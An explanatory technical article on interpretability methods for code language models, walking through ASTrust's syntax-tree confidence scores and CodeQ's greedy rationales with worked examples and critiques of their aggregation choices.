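# Explaining language models for source code through program syntax and across large sets of code

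## What a code model predicts and what an explanation can claim

A code model is a language model that has learned to predict source code. Programmers use such models to finish half-written lines, draft functions, write tests and repair bugs. For all of these tasks, the model repeatedly takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. Anyone with access to a model's raw outputs can read these probabilities, but a programmer can learn little from several hundred numbers, one per fragment, about why the code looks as it does or which part of it to distrust.

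Two methods from a research group at William & Mary try to make a model's behaviour readable by grouping data about its predictions according to program syntax. *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASTrust, which reports how confident a model is in familiar constructs such as loops, conditions and data types. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeQ, which looks for the parts of the input that lead to a prediction and groups them by syntax. Both methods can also combine results over many pieces of code to describe the model as well as individual outputs.

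Language models now write a large amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The figure counts lines that reached production and that the company could attribute to Claude. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found a lower share in the United States, where AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on GitHub. Anthropic also reports that its engineers now direct and review more than they type, and that human review has become a bottleneck. A reliable sign of where a model was guessing would help such reviewers a good deal.

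### From scores to probabilities

The following Python function is meant to count how often a character occurs in a string. It is lightly adapted from an example that Palacio and colleagues ran through GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

```python
# Return how often the character appears in the string
def countCharts(string, character):
    count = 0
    for letter in string:
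        if letter = charac:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The `if` line contains two mistakes, both in the original. It uses a single equals sign, which assigns a value in Python, where a comparison needs `==`, so the program will not run. It also uses the name `charac`, which doesn't exist in the function; the parameter is `character`.

A model of this type reads from left to right. The units it reads and predicts are tokens, and its vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it knows. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

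P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎) = exp(y_wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the token at position i, w₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it, and yⱼ is the score of token j. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. For example, suppose an invented vocabulary has three tokens that could follow `if letter`, with scores of 2 for `==`, 1 for `=` and 0 for `in`. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Software that always picks the most probable token will write `==`, but software that draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, a common setting, will write the faulty `=` about one time in four.

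A token's softmax probability depends on the scores of the competing tokens. Where the function names its loop variable, `letter`, `char` and `c` would all be acceptable, so a model may divide its probability among them and give each a low value. A low probability can therefore reflect uncertainty about the program or just a choice between acceptable names. Researchers can also feed existing code to the model and read off the probability of each token that actually follows, which lets them measure confidence over large collections of human-written code.

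Tokens seldom coincide with the units of a programming language. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, merges character sequences that often occur together in a body of text and takes no account of grammar. In the example, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits both parameter names. Palacio and colleagues show these probabilities for the parameter list:

| Token | Probability | Part of the program |
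|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0.07 | opening parenthesis |
| `str` | 0.4 | first half of `string` |
| `ing` | 0.4 | second half of `string` |
| `,` | 0.5 | comma |
| `char` | 0.1 | first half of `character` |
| `acter` | 0.1 | second half of `character` |
| `)` | 0.1 | closing parenthesis |

To a programmer, `string` is one name. If a model predicts it as two fragments, each with probability 0.4, the probability of producing both in turn is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, while their average is 0.4. Any method that reports confidence in an identifier therefore has to choose a rule for combining the fragments' probabilities, and that choice affects the result.

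### The program as a tree

A parser recovers the units that the tokenizer ignores. It works from a grammar, which consists of terminal symbols (the words and signs that appear in the text), non-terminal symbols (the larger constructs), rules for what each construct may contain, and a symbol to start from. The result is a syntax tree. For the counting function its upper part looks like this:

```
function_definition
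├─ def
├─ identifier        countCharts
├─ parameters
│  ├─ (
│  ├─ identifier     string       tokens: str, ing
│  ├─ ,
│  ├─ identifier     character    tokens: char, acter
│  └─ )
├─ :
└─ block             the body, with the loop inside it
```

The nodes `function_definition`, `parameters` and `block` are non-terminal, meaning that each stands for a construct and has children. The leaves are terminal nodes and correspond to pieces of text. Palacio and colleagues hold that a terminal node may contain several tokens, but that each token belongs to at most one terminal node. A tokenizer with a single token for `):` would break that rule because the token would cover two leaves.

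A concrete syntax tree has leaves for details such as commas and parentheses, which an abstract syntax tree (AST) omits. Tree-sitter, the parser generator behind both ASTrust and CodeQ, builds concrete trees. It also distinguishes the nodes that are named in the grammar, so other software can skip the punctuation and treat the tree much like an AST. Palacio and colleagues use "AST" even for trees that include the punctuation.

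Code models often work on programs that someone is still typing, which a strict parser would reject. Tree-sitter is designed to give useful results despite syntax errors. It puts text it does not recognise under a node labelled ERROR. If it can recover by assuming a token is missing, it inserts a zero-width MISSING node. For instance, if the counting function broke off just after `character`, a MISSING node could stand in for the closing parenthesis. The line `if letter = charac:` also requires recovery, because Python's grammar does not allow an ordinary assignment as a condition.

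When a parser recovers from a syntax error, the resulting parse is a guess. *Is tree-sitter good enough?*, a blog post on choosing a parser, recommends a hand-written parser when autocompletion is a key use, because completion requires very accurate parses of text full of errors. Explanations that depend on syntax have the same problem, since a wrong parse assigns a token's score to the wrong construct.

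### What test results leave out

Most evaluations of code models either run the generated program or compare its text with a reference solution. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. It is the usual score on the HumanEval programming problems. Exact match requires the output to equal the reference. CodeBLEU gives partial credit for similar wording and structure.

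These scores would conflict for the counting function. The program does not run, so it passes no tests, but it would score well on textual overlap because it differs from a correct version in only two places. Neither result shows whether the model was uncertain at the `=`, or which words in the prompt led to `charac`. A correct program would reveal no more about the model because, as Khati and colleagues point out, a model can produce correct code by relying on spurious patterns in the input that do not carry over to other cases. Palacio and colleagues also object that a single aggregate score hides what happened in the individual predictions.

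### Confidence, input and internals

Suppose a model has just written the `=`. A programmer might want to know how confident the model was, and the softmax probability is the natural measure. The programmer might also ask what in the preceding text led to the symbol. It could be the line `count = 0`, which contains the same sign, or the comment at the top. An answer may be an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed, or a rationale, a small set of input tokens that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. The programmer might also ask what happened inside the network. One approach is probing, in which researchers train a separate, usually simple, model on the network's internal representations to find out whether they encode some property, such as whether the current position is inside a condition.

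None of these answers can replace another. A probability of 0.9 doesn't show which input produced it, and a rationale may accurately explain a wrong prediction. A successful probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the model used it.

Palacio and colleagues somewhat blur the distinction between a model's output and its reasoning process when they propose confidence as a proxy for that process. ASTrust uses only the model's final probabilities, not the computation that produces them. Elsewhere they distinguish ASTrust from probing and say its purpose is to estimate whether the predicted syntax is correct, which is a better description of what it can do. That purpose still requires calibration, a match between the model's probabilities and how often it is right, and they state this assumption openly.

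### One snippet or many

A local explanation concerns one prediction or one snippet of code. In an example from Khati and colleagues, a model has predicted `else`, and CodeQ picks out tokens in the prompt, among them `if` and, less obviously, `Python`. A global explanation summarises a model's behaviour over many snippets. Researchers repeat the local measurement on a large set of snippets and report averages, counts or distributions. The summary does not cover every input the model might receive, and "global" does not mean that the model reads a whole repository at once.

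Aggregating results across many pieces of code makes it possible to test general claims, such as Khati and colleagues' example that a model "consistently understands conditional logic". One faulty condition, like the one in the counting function, might be an isolated error or part of a pattern, and it takes many conditions to tell which. But aggregation loses detail, since a model with high average confidence on conditions may still have had low confidence in this particular `=`. The average also depends on which code the researchers sampled.

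### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation can convince its reader even if it misdescribes the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two properties that people easily confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans.

The paper's example of an explanation that is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful comes from a system with an extra component, trained on reasons that people wrote, that writes a reason for each decision. For the `if` line, such a component might write "the model compares each letter with the requested character". This would sound just as plausible if the model had in fact copied the pattern of an earlier line. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case when the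 interpretation has legal consequences.

Asking the code model to explain itself does not avoid the problem, because its answer is also a series of predicted tokens. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer, could make a model's explanations of itself less faithful.

An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. A complete log of the arithmetic that led to the `=` would be faithful, but no programmer would find it convincing or know what to do with it. CodeQ's rationales may be a milder case. Khati and colleagues compared them with human developers' explanations in a study with 37 participants. For code completion, the Jaccard similarity (the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either) was 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small overlap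 is evidence against the rationales' plausibility, but it does not settle whether they are faithful, since a model may rely on things that no programmer would mention. Khati and colleagues claim that the rationales are faithful "by design" because the selected tokens preserve the model's prediction. However, the fact that a few tokens are enough for a prediction does not prove that the model relied on them when it had the full text.

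An explanation's usefulness depends on what someone can do with it. An ordinary code checker that flags `charac` as an undefined name helps the programmer repair the function, even though it never consults the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes of human explanations, including learning, teaching, assigning blame to a component, and persuasion. It treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, and considers the pursuit of plausibility in AI an ethical issue. This matters in code review, where an explanation that merely reassures the reviewer does the most harm on the lines that need a second look.

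Researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinces them, and can give programmers a task to see whether it helps. They have no equally direct test of faithfulness, because they cannot observe the model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* noted in 2024 that the field had no agreed metric, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis with faithfulness as a core theme, still treats its validation as an open problem. Researchers instead use proxies, each of which has its own assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. One proxy is to delete the tokens that an explanation marks as important and see whether the prediction changes. But the remaining text is broken and unlike most of what the model learned from, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

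## Assigning model confidence to parts of the syntax tree

The William & Mary group first published its confidence method as ASTxplainer, in *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023). ASTxplainer scores each node of the syntax tree, analyses those scores causally and visualises them. ASTrust followed a year later with new terminology and almost the same calculation. Both methods work on an already trained model without further training. They read the probability of each token from the model's last layer, match the tokens with the leaves of the tree, combine the probabilities into scores for larger constructs, and sort the constructs into ten categories. For a large set of programs, they then summarise the scores by category.

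### Matching tokens with leaves

The parser records where in the text each node starts and ends. ASTxplainer goes through the nodes and collects, for each one, the tokens that lie between those two positions. In the counting function, the identifier `string` receives `str` and `ing`, and the `parameters` node above it receives all seven tokens of the parameter list. Palacio and colleagues write this as an alignment function:

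δ : N → s₍≤ᵢ₎

N is the set of nodes, both leaves and larger constructs, and s₍≤ᵢ₎ is a stretch of tokens from the snippet.

In ASTrust the function runs in the other direction. It starts from the tokens, w, and returns the leaves, λ, to which they belong:

δ : w₍≤ᵢ₎ → λ

Larger constructs enter only in the next step.

The two versions differ in how they treat a token that covers two leaves, such as `):`. Taken literally, ASTxplainer's rule counts this token only towards the function definition that contains both leaves, because the token fits inside neither. The many-to-one mapping that Palacio and colleagues define for ASTrust does not cover such tokens. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a separate tool that also combines token scores over Tree-sitter nodes. It assigns these tokens by a fixed order of priority in which, for example, identifiers rank above delimiters. A token made of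 a parenthesis and the start of a name would then count towards the name, whose score would partly reflect how predictable the parenthesis was.

How often leaves and tokens fail to line up depends on the tokenizer. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, includes a measure that could help estimate this. It gives the share of leaves whose start and end both fall on token boundaries. The mismatch also affects the model's probabilities. *TokDrift* (2025) tested nine code models on repair, summarization and translation, and found that changes that preserve a program's meaning, such as adding whitespace or renaming an identifier, can shift the output substantially. Two equivalent versions of a function may therefore get different confidence scores.

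### Combining the probabilities

A second function, θ, turns the matched probabilities into one score per node. ASTxplainer defines it as the median of the node's tokens:

θ : N → median(δ(N))

ASTrust calls the step clustering and also defines it using the median. Both papers let the user choose the average, the median or the maximum, and both report using the median in their own studies.

The example in both papers does not follow that definition. The tree shows 0.234 for the parameter list, which is the mean of its five leaf scores (0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1). Other rules give very different results:

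| Rule | Score for the parameter list |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.5 |
| Mean of the seven tokens | 0.239 |
| Mean of the five leaves | 0.234 |
| Median, of leaves or of tokens | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 0.07 |
| Product of the seven tokens | 0.0000056 |

A programmer might read 0.5 as a toss-up and 0.1 as a sign that something is wrong with the list. The product, about 1 in 180,000, is the only figure in the table that is the probability of the whole list. It would make a poor score because it shrinks with every added token, so long constructs would always look worse than short ones. But without the product, the number on a node describes a typical token inside it and is not the probability of any event, so 0.234 does not mean that such parameter lists are right 23% of the time.

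The two means differ slightly because `string` and `character` count once each as leaves but twice each as tokens. The difference can be large in a larger construct. For example, if a node's two children are a block of 100 tokens that scores 0.7 and a single colon that scores 0.1, averaging the children gives 0.4 and averaging the tokens gives 0.69. Neither paper makes clear which average "hierarchical" aggregation should use, since the formulas refer to tokens and the worked example uses leaves.

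A summary can also hide a single bad token, which is a more serious problem for anyone reviewing code. One participant in ASTrust's user study pointed to an `=` with a probability of 0.0096. Suppose such a token appears in a condition with six others, each at 0.9. The median and the maximum are both 0.9, and the mean is 0.77. Both papers use 0.6 as the threshold for acceptable confidence, though ASTrust's users can change it, so the condition passes by mean, median or maximum. The median would stay at 0.9 even if three of the seven tokens were as unlikely as the `=`. One unlikely token does lower the mean, but by less in a larger node. Snippets in ASTrust's dataset study had 104 tokens on average, and at that length one such token lowers a mean of 0.9 to 0.89.

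*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) describes the same weakness for entropy, a measure that is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. It argues that a few tokens often decide whether a program works, which it calls token fragility, and that averaging over the whole output dilutes them. It instead uses the highest token entropy in the program, or the average of the K highest. This is the opposite of ASTrust's maximum, which picks out the token the model was most sure of. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses a similarly strict rule to label faulty code, counting a line as incorrect if even one of its tokens is, ignoring whitespace and comments.

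Strict rules cause false alarms. *Code Is More Than Text* acknowledges that a single peak in entropy may be noise. A free choice between `letter` and `char` would also set off a warning as easily as a real mistake. The median works well for describing how predictable loops are across thousands of programs, where a few odd tokens should not dominate. The lowest scores are more useful to a reviewer looking for the fault in one function. ASTrust's tree can still show these scores at the leaves, but the reviewer has to look there, and the trees are large. The snippets in the dataset study had 166 nodes on average, so a complete tree contains more numbers than the list of tokens it is supposed to make readable.

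### The ten categories

To get from a tree to a short description, Palacio and colleagues assigned Python node types to ten syntax categories by hand. ASTxplainer calls the node types abstract syntax concepts and ASTrust calls them subcategories. They include the following:

| Category | Examples of node types |
|---|---|
| Decisions | `if_statement`, `if` |
| Iterations | `for_statement`, `while_statement` |
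| Exceptions | `try_statement`, `raise` |
| Functional Programming | `lambda`, `list_comprehension`, `if_clause` |
| Operators | `comparison_operator`, `boolean_operator` |
| Data Structures | `dictionary` |
| Data Types | `integer`, `float` |
| Testing | `assert_statement` |
| Scope | `return_statement`, `)`, `]` |
| Natural Language | `identifier`, `string`, `comment` |

Palacio and colleagues do not claim that their list of categories is complete, and they expect it to carry over to other languages with similar syntax trees. Some of the category names can mislead. Scope includes closing brackets, which are often easy to predict from the preceding code, so a high Scope score does not necessarily mean that a model tracks which variables are visible where. Natural Language includes every variable name. Conditions inside list comprehensions fall under Functional Programming, so the Decisions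 score does not cover all conditions.

The categories also overlap, because syntax trees are nested. In the counting function, the `if_statement` node contains the condition and the line below it, which raises the count by one, and the `for_statement` contains all of that. A faulty `=` therefore affects the scores of both constructs, and a loop's score is mostly a score of the code inside it. This complicates the group's suggestion in the ASTxplainer paper that models trained largely on ordinary text do well on Iterations because `for` and `while` are also English words. That could explain a high probability for the keyword, but the keyword is one token among many in a `for_statement`.

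### Scoring a whole dataset

For the global explanation, Palacio and colleagues ran existing Python code through twelve open models. They kept the probability of the actual next token at each position, aligned and aggregated these probabilities into 32 node types, then mapped the node types to the ten categories. A construct missing from a snippet gets an empty value, so a function without a `lambda` doesn't count as a failure on lambdas.

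They then used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling the results with replacement and recomputing the summary for each sample. The paper reports 500 samplings with the median as the summary, although another passage refers to estimating the mean. Bootstrapping can show how much a score would vary with a different draw of snippets, but the published tables give one number per category, without a range, so readers cannot see that variation. Resampling also cannot correct for an unsuitable aggregation rule, since every sample uses the same one.

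The scores in this study measure how much probability the model gave to code that people wrote. If a programmer named a loop variable `letter` and the model gave `letter` 0.3 and `char` 0.6, the study records 0.3, even though the model would have completed the line quite confidently with `char`.

In generated code, a low score has other causes. If the software always picks the most probable token, a low score means that no token had a high probability. If it samples tokens at random, a low score can also mean that another token was much more probable but wasn't drawn. *Protocode* (Bodla and Yang, 2025) criticises ASTrust for not justifying its choice between these methods. The criticism applies only to explanations of generated snippets, because the tokens in the dataset study are fixed in advance.

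Testing a model on existing code also keeps its mistakes from affecting later predictions, because it predicts each token from the human-written code before it. In real use, a wrong name on line two remains in the input when the model writes line three. The category scores therefore measure how well a model predicts correct code one token at a time, which is easier than writing a function unaided.

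The category scores of all twelve models are identical to two decimals in the two papers. The 2023 table also has a column headed "Global", which Palacio and colleagues computed by aggregating each model's node scores. The same twelve values appear in the 2024 table as the models' "intrinsic" performance, where they serve as a conventional baseline for comparison with the ASTrust scores. If the 2023 description is right, the baseline is an overall average of the method's own scores, so its agreement with them does not independently support them.

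### Why syntax

Although programmers care about what code does, Palacio and colleagues give two reasons for grouping confidence by syntax rather than by meaning. First, descriptions of meaning often refer to syntax anyway. They cite the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, where a function's purpose is to "convert an array" of Legendre series coefficients, and an array is a data structure. Second, explaining confidence by meaning would require judging what the code is for. People differ on this, and a wrong judgement would damage the trust that the method is meant to build.

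The second reason is better because anyone using the same parser and list of categories can reproduce and check the grouping, at least for code that parses. The NumPy example supports less than intended. "Array" may correspond to a syntax category, but nothing in a syntax tree corresponds to the coefficients of a Legendre series, the part of the sentence that distinguishes this function from others that convert arrays.

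The counting function shows a drawback of this choice. The parser treats both `charac` and `character` as identifiers, so both fall under Natural Language. The fact that `charac` is undefined concerns the program's meaning, and ASTrust can draw attention to it only if the model gave the wrong name a low probability. If the model repeated the mistake confidently, the tree would make the code look reliable. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) makes a related criticism of ASTrust and similar methods, that their explanations often differ from how developers think about and review code.

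### What kind of explanation this is

In 2023 the group used "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. By 2024 it used "explainability" for exploring a model's inner mechanisms to find out how it reaches a decision, and "interpretability" for connecting the model's predictions with a concept that people understand. ASTrust is an interpretability method in this sense, with syntax as the concept.

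The label is correct by that definition, but the definition is easy to meet. Grouping the probabilities by line number would also meet it, since programmers understand lines, and TokenScope offers that grouping as one of its five views. The definition does not require the concept to play any part in how the model works. Two models that assigned the same probabilities to the same tokens would receive identical trees, even if one had relied on the comment above the function and the other had memorised the function from its training data.

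The calculation can assign token confidence to constructs, but it cannot identify what in the prompt caused a prediction, because it never compares that prediction with the model's output for a different prompt. Some of the group's wording implies that it can. A blog post on ASTxplainer, *Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntax Structures*, calls the predictions "the what" and the programming concepts "the why". A sample explanation in the ASTrust paper says that a predicted parameter type "may be incorrect due to low confidence". Low confidence gives the reader a reason to suspect the type, but it did not make the type wrong. The paper also concludes from its causal analysis that the explanations represent "the syntax learning mechanisms of LLMs", which would be explainability in the paper's own stricter sense. Elsewhere, the blog post states a more modest aim, a fine-grained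 explanation of accuracy-based metrics, which fits the method well.

### Access to the probabilities

ASTrust needs a probability for every token it scores. These are easy to get from an open model, because the software that runs it computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. The software can then keep the value for the token in question and discard the rest, and Palacio and colleagues stored one value per position in their dataset study. Bodla and Yang object in *Protocode* that random sampling would force ASTrust to store the whole vocabulary's probabilities at every step, using more memory as the output grows, but the calculation needs only the one value per position. *Protocode* also passes token scores up the tree, but it replaces the probabilities with a measure of how strongly worked examples in the prompt influenced each token, so its scores don't measure the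 model's confidence.

Vendors of closed models decide what data to return with the generated text. Palacio and colleagues left out models based on GPT-4 because OpenAI's API restricted access to the softmax values. At the end of 2025, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* still described the need for token-level confidence or internal states as a barrier to using such methods on proprietary models. TokenScope has the same limitation in 2026, and it also needs attention weights (numbers inside the network that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones).

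Vendors differ in which token probabilities they return and can change this with a new release, so a team has to check the interface for the model it uses. Assigning confidence to the syntax tree of newly generated code requires only the probability of each token the model produced. Repeating the dataset study also requires the probability of each token that a programmer chose, however low that probability is. A list of the few most probable candidates will often omit that token, especially where the model's predictions differ most from the human code.

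## Finding the input tokens behind a prediction and grouping them by syntax

CodeQ looks for the part of the prompt that led to a name such as `charac` in the counting function by running the model again on selected parts of the input. Its search procedure, greedy rationalization, comes from the paper *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. Vafa, Deng and colleagues tried the procedure on English text and on translation from German, and released their code as *sequential rationales* (2021). The William & Mary group later applied the procedure to source code.

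### Greedy rationalization

The aim is to find the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model would still make the same prediction. For the token wₜ at position t, that set is

r̂ = arg min |r|, subject to arg max P(w′ | wᵣ) = wₜ

Here r is a set of positions before t, |r| is its size, and wᵣ denotes the tokens at those positions. The condition requires wₜ to have the highest probability in the vocabulary when the model sees only wᵣ, but that probability can be lower than it was given the full prompt. For example, if wₜ has a probability of 0.9 given the full prompt and 0.2 given the rationale, the rationale still counts as long as no other token is more probable.

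Testing every set would take too long. Twenty tokens of context already have more than a million subsets, and each further token doubles the number. Greedy rationalization instead builds up a single set. It starts with an empty context, tries each earlier token on its own, and keeps the one that gives the target the highest probability. It then tries each remaining token together with the first, again keeps the best, and continues in the same way:

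r⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ { arg maxⱼ P(wₜ | tokens at r⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ {j}) }

The index j runs over the positions not yet chosen. The search stops as soon as the target is the model's top prediction.

Suppose a model has written `letter` after `if` in the counting function. The context has only four tokens to keep the example small, and all the probabilities are invented.

| Tokens the model sees | Probability of `letter` | Top prediction |
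|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | `import` |
| `for` | 0.05 | `i` |
| `letter` | 0.20 | `=` |
| `in` | 0.04 | `range` |
| `if` | 0.15 | `not` |
| `letter`, `for` | 0.30 | `in` |
| `letter`, `in` | 0.25 | `string` |
| `letter`, `if` | 0.55 | `letter` |

The search selects the earlier `letter` in the first round and `if` in the second. The target now ranks first, so the rationale is `letter` and `if`. The search ran the model seven times, not counting the check on the empty context.

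Greedy search can miss the smallest set because it never drops a token it has chosen. Suppose `in` alone had given the target 0.30, so the search started with `in`. Suppose also that adding `letter` brought the target to 0.40, with `string` still ahead at 0.45, and that no other second token did better. The search would then need a third token, perhaps `if`. It would return all three tokens without ever trying `letter` and `if` as a pair, although those two are enough.

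In practice, greedy search may come close to finding the smallest set. Vafa and colleagues compared it with exhaustive search on word analogies, using the English language model GPT-2 Medium. They report that greedy rationales were 1.1 times as long as the minimum, while rationales from methods based on gradients or attention weights were between 2.3 and 7.0 times as long. But exhaustive search is feasible only where a short rationale exists, so the result is weak evidence about predictions that need many tokens. There may also be several smallest sets. If a name occurs twice in the prompt and either occurrence would be enough, the search returns only one of them, which does not show that the other had no effect.

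The stopping rule causes problems when software samples tokens at random. In their example code, Vafa and colleagues always generate the most probable token, so the full context always satisfies the rule. Random sampling sometimes produces a less probable token, such as an `=` with a probability of 0.24 when `==` has 0.67, and then even the full context fails the rule. The search may use up the whole input, or it may stop early at a fragment that happens to make `=` the most probable token. That fragment would then be given as the explanation for `=`, even though the model ranked `==` higher in the full context. Reviewers often most want explanations for unlikely tokens like this one.

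### Preparing the model for missing tokens

Vafa and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model can continue "I ate some ice cream because I was", but not sensibly if "ate", "ice" and the second "I" are missing. Greedy rationalization requires the model to make predictions from far fewer tokens, sometimes only one.

Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on text from which they have removed tokens at random, a method they call word dropout. In their recommended settings for a language model, dropout applies with probability 0.5. Each time it applies, the code draws a number between one and the length of the sequence and removes that many tokens, so the model trains on text ranging from nearly complete to almost empty.

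A model is "compatible" if its predictions from different parts of a context are all consistent with one joint distribution over whole sequences. For example, the prediction from `if` alone should equal the average of the predictions from all full contexts that contain that `if`, weighted by each context's probability. Training with dropout moves a model towards compatibility but does not guarantee it.

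CodeQ's settings come from the first version of the method, which Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025) published as *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*. The model was codeparrot-small, which has 110 million parameters and accepts at most 1,024 tokens. The group fine-tuned it on its original training dataset, about five million Python samples from GitHub, for 60,000 steps with one batch per step. They used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a word dropout rate of 0.5. If that rate works as it does in Vafa and colleagues' code, about half of the training examples lost some tokens, rather than every example losing half of its tokens.

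A CodeQ explanation describes a fine-tuned copy of the model that someone wanted to explain. Fine-tuning does not seem to harm performance on complete inputs. Vafa and colleagues report a translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations) of 34.76 before and 34.78 after. For GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on unseen web text fell from 19.97 to 17.61, and lower perplexity means better prediction. These scores do not measure whether the two models rely on the same tokens, and the change in perplexity means that the predictions did shift. Anyone who wants to apply the explanation to the original model should at least check how often the two models make the same prediction on the same prompts.

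Fine-tuning also requires the model's weights, which rules out closed models even where the vendor returns token probabilities.

### From tokens to syntax categories

In the group's recurring example, the rationale for `else` consists of `Python`, `if`, `If`, `self`, a newline, `context` and `=`. Palacio and colleagues note that `if` and `If` come from the English part of the prompt, not from a conditional statement that the `else` could belong to. A plain list of tokens doesn't show this difference, which is a good argument for labelling each token by its role in the program.

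CodeQ first repeats the greedy search for every token it is to explain. It records the results in a rationale matrix with a row for each source token and a column for each target. In the 2026 version, Khati and colleagues define a cell as 1 if the source token belongs to the target's rationale and 0 if it does not. Take the four tokens `if letter == character`, with each name treated as one token, and suppose that the search has produced these rationales (again invented):

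| Source ↓ / target → | `if` | `letter` | `==` | `character` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `letter` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `==` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `character` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model needed `if` to predict `letter`, `letter` to predict `==`, and both `if` and `==` to predict `character`. Every entry below the diagonal is 0 because the model reads from left to right, so a later token can't help predict an earlier one.

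The mapping step replaces each token with its category. `if` is a conditional, `==` is an operator, and both names are identifiers. Adding up the cells that now share a row and a column gives a smaller matrix:

| Source ↓ / target → | Conditionals | Identifiers | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionals | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifiers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Operators | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding up is only one possible rule for filling a cell. Khati and colleagues write that a cell reflects "the presence or intensity" of a rationale, and a cell that recorded only presence would hold 1 where this table has 2.

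The smaller matrix doesn't preserve the order of the tokens, as both versions of the paper acknowledge. If the line used `<` instead of `==`, swapping the two names would reverse the meaning of the condition, but the same pattern of rationales would give the same matrix. The smaller matrix also omits distance, so an identifier two tokens back counts the same as one at the top of the file. The first matrix could only be filled above the diagonal, but the smaller one shows identifiers influencing operators and operators influencing identifiers, which a reader could mistake for a mutual dependence.

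The mapping also splits up the sets. `if` and `==` were enough for `character` only in combination, but they are now in separate cells, and one of them shares its cell with the rationale for `letter`. The small matrix therefore doesn't show which categories worked together. The token lists have the defining property of a rationale, that the whole set is enough for the prediction, but the category table made from them does not.

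The mapping creates some of the dependencies. If the tokenizer splits `character` into `char` and `acter`, the second fragment will often depend on the first, so the table will show identifiers depending on identifiers. Palacio and colleagues found that several categories strongly influenced themselves, and they attribute this to the mapping.

The two versions also describe the cells differently. The 2025 paper describes them as estimated probabilities. The 2026 paper defines them as 0 or 1 but then reports median rationale probabilities, which cannot come from a matrix of zeros and ones. If a cell contains the target's probability once the search has added the source token, then in the toy run `letter` would get 0.20 and `if` would get 0.55. But the 0.55 includes the effect of `letter`, and adding `if` raised the probability by only 0.35. Tokens that the search adds late would therefore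 look more influential than they are.

### The categories for Python and Java

For Python, CodeQ takes the type of the syntax-tree leaf to which a token belongs and assigns it to a category. It then sorts the categories into groups:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Semantic | structural, statements, types, with, oop (object-oriented programming), conditionals, loops, asserts, bool, exceptions |
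| Natural language in code | identifiers, string, comments |
| Non-semantic | expression, punctuation, operators, return, functional |
| Error | errors |

A second set of categories covers ordinary language. The text-processing library NLTK labels words in comments, strings and identifiers as nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on. Users can replace these categories with their own.

Several labels are easy to misread. Operators count as non-semantic, although the choice between `<` and `<=` can determine whether a program is correct. Khati and colleagues list "structural" under the semantic group but later treat heavy use of it as a sign that the model relies on shallow syntax. "Errors" refers to text that the parser could not fit into the grammar, not to mistakes by the model. Much of this text may be well-formed English, since docstrings (the descriptions that accompany Python functions) ended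 up in this category. Palacio and colleagues repeated the analysis with docstrings labelled as natural language and report that the distribution of rationales hardly changed.

Working from leaves avoids the nesting that affects ASTrust's scores. The keyword `for` can count as a loop token, while the names in the loop body count as identifiers. A function with one loop therefore has few loop tokens and many identifiers and punctuation marks, and even a random search would return more identifiers than loop tokens. The group's claim that codeparrot-small prefers surface syntax to program logic depends partly on such counts.

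For Java, the task was to write a unit test, and CodeQ also groups tokens by where they appear in the class. One category is the focal method, which the test is meant to check. Others include the class declaration, the constructor, method signatures (a method's name, parameters and return type, without its body) and fields (the class's variables). These categories follow eWASH, a way of selecting context from long source files by their syntax.

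A token can have both a syntax label and a location label. For example, `String` in a field declaration is a data type by syntax and part of a field by location. The location labels restore a little of the information that the syntax mapping removes, because they distinguish a type that appears in the method under test from the same type elsewhere in the class.

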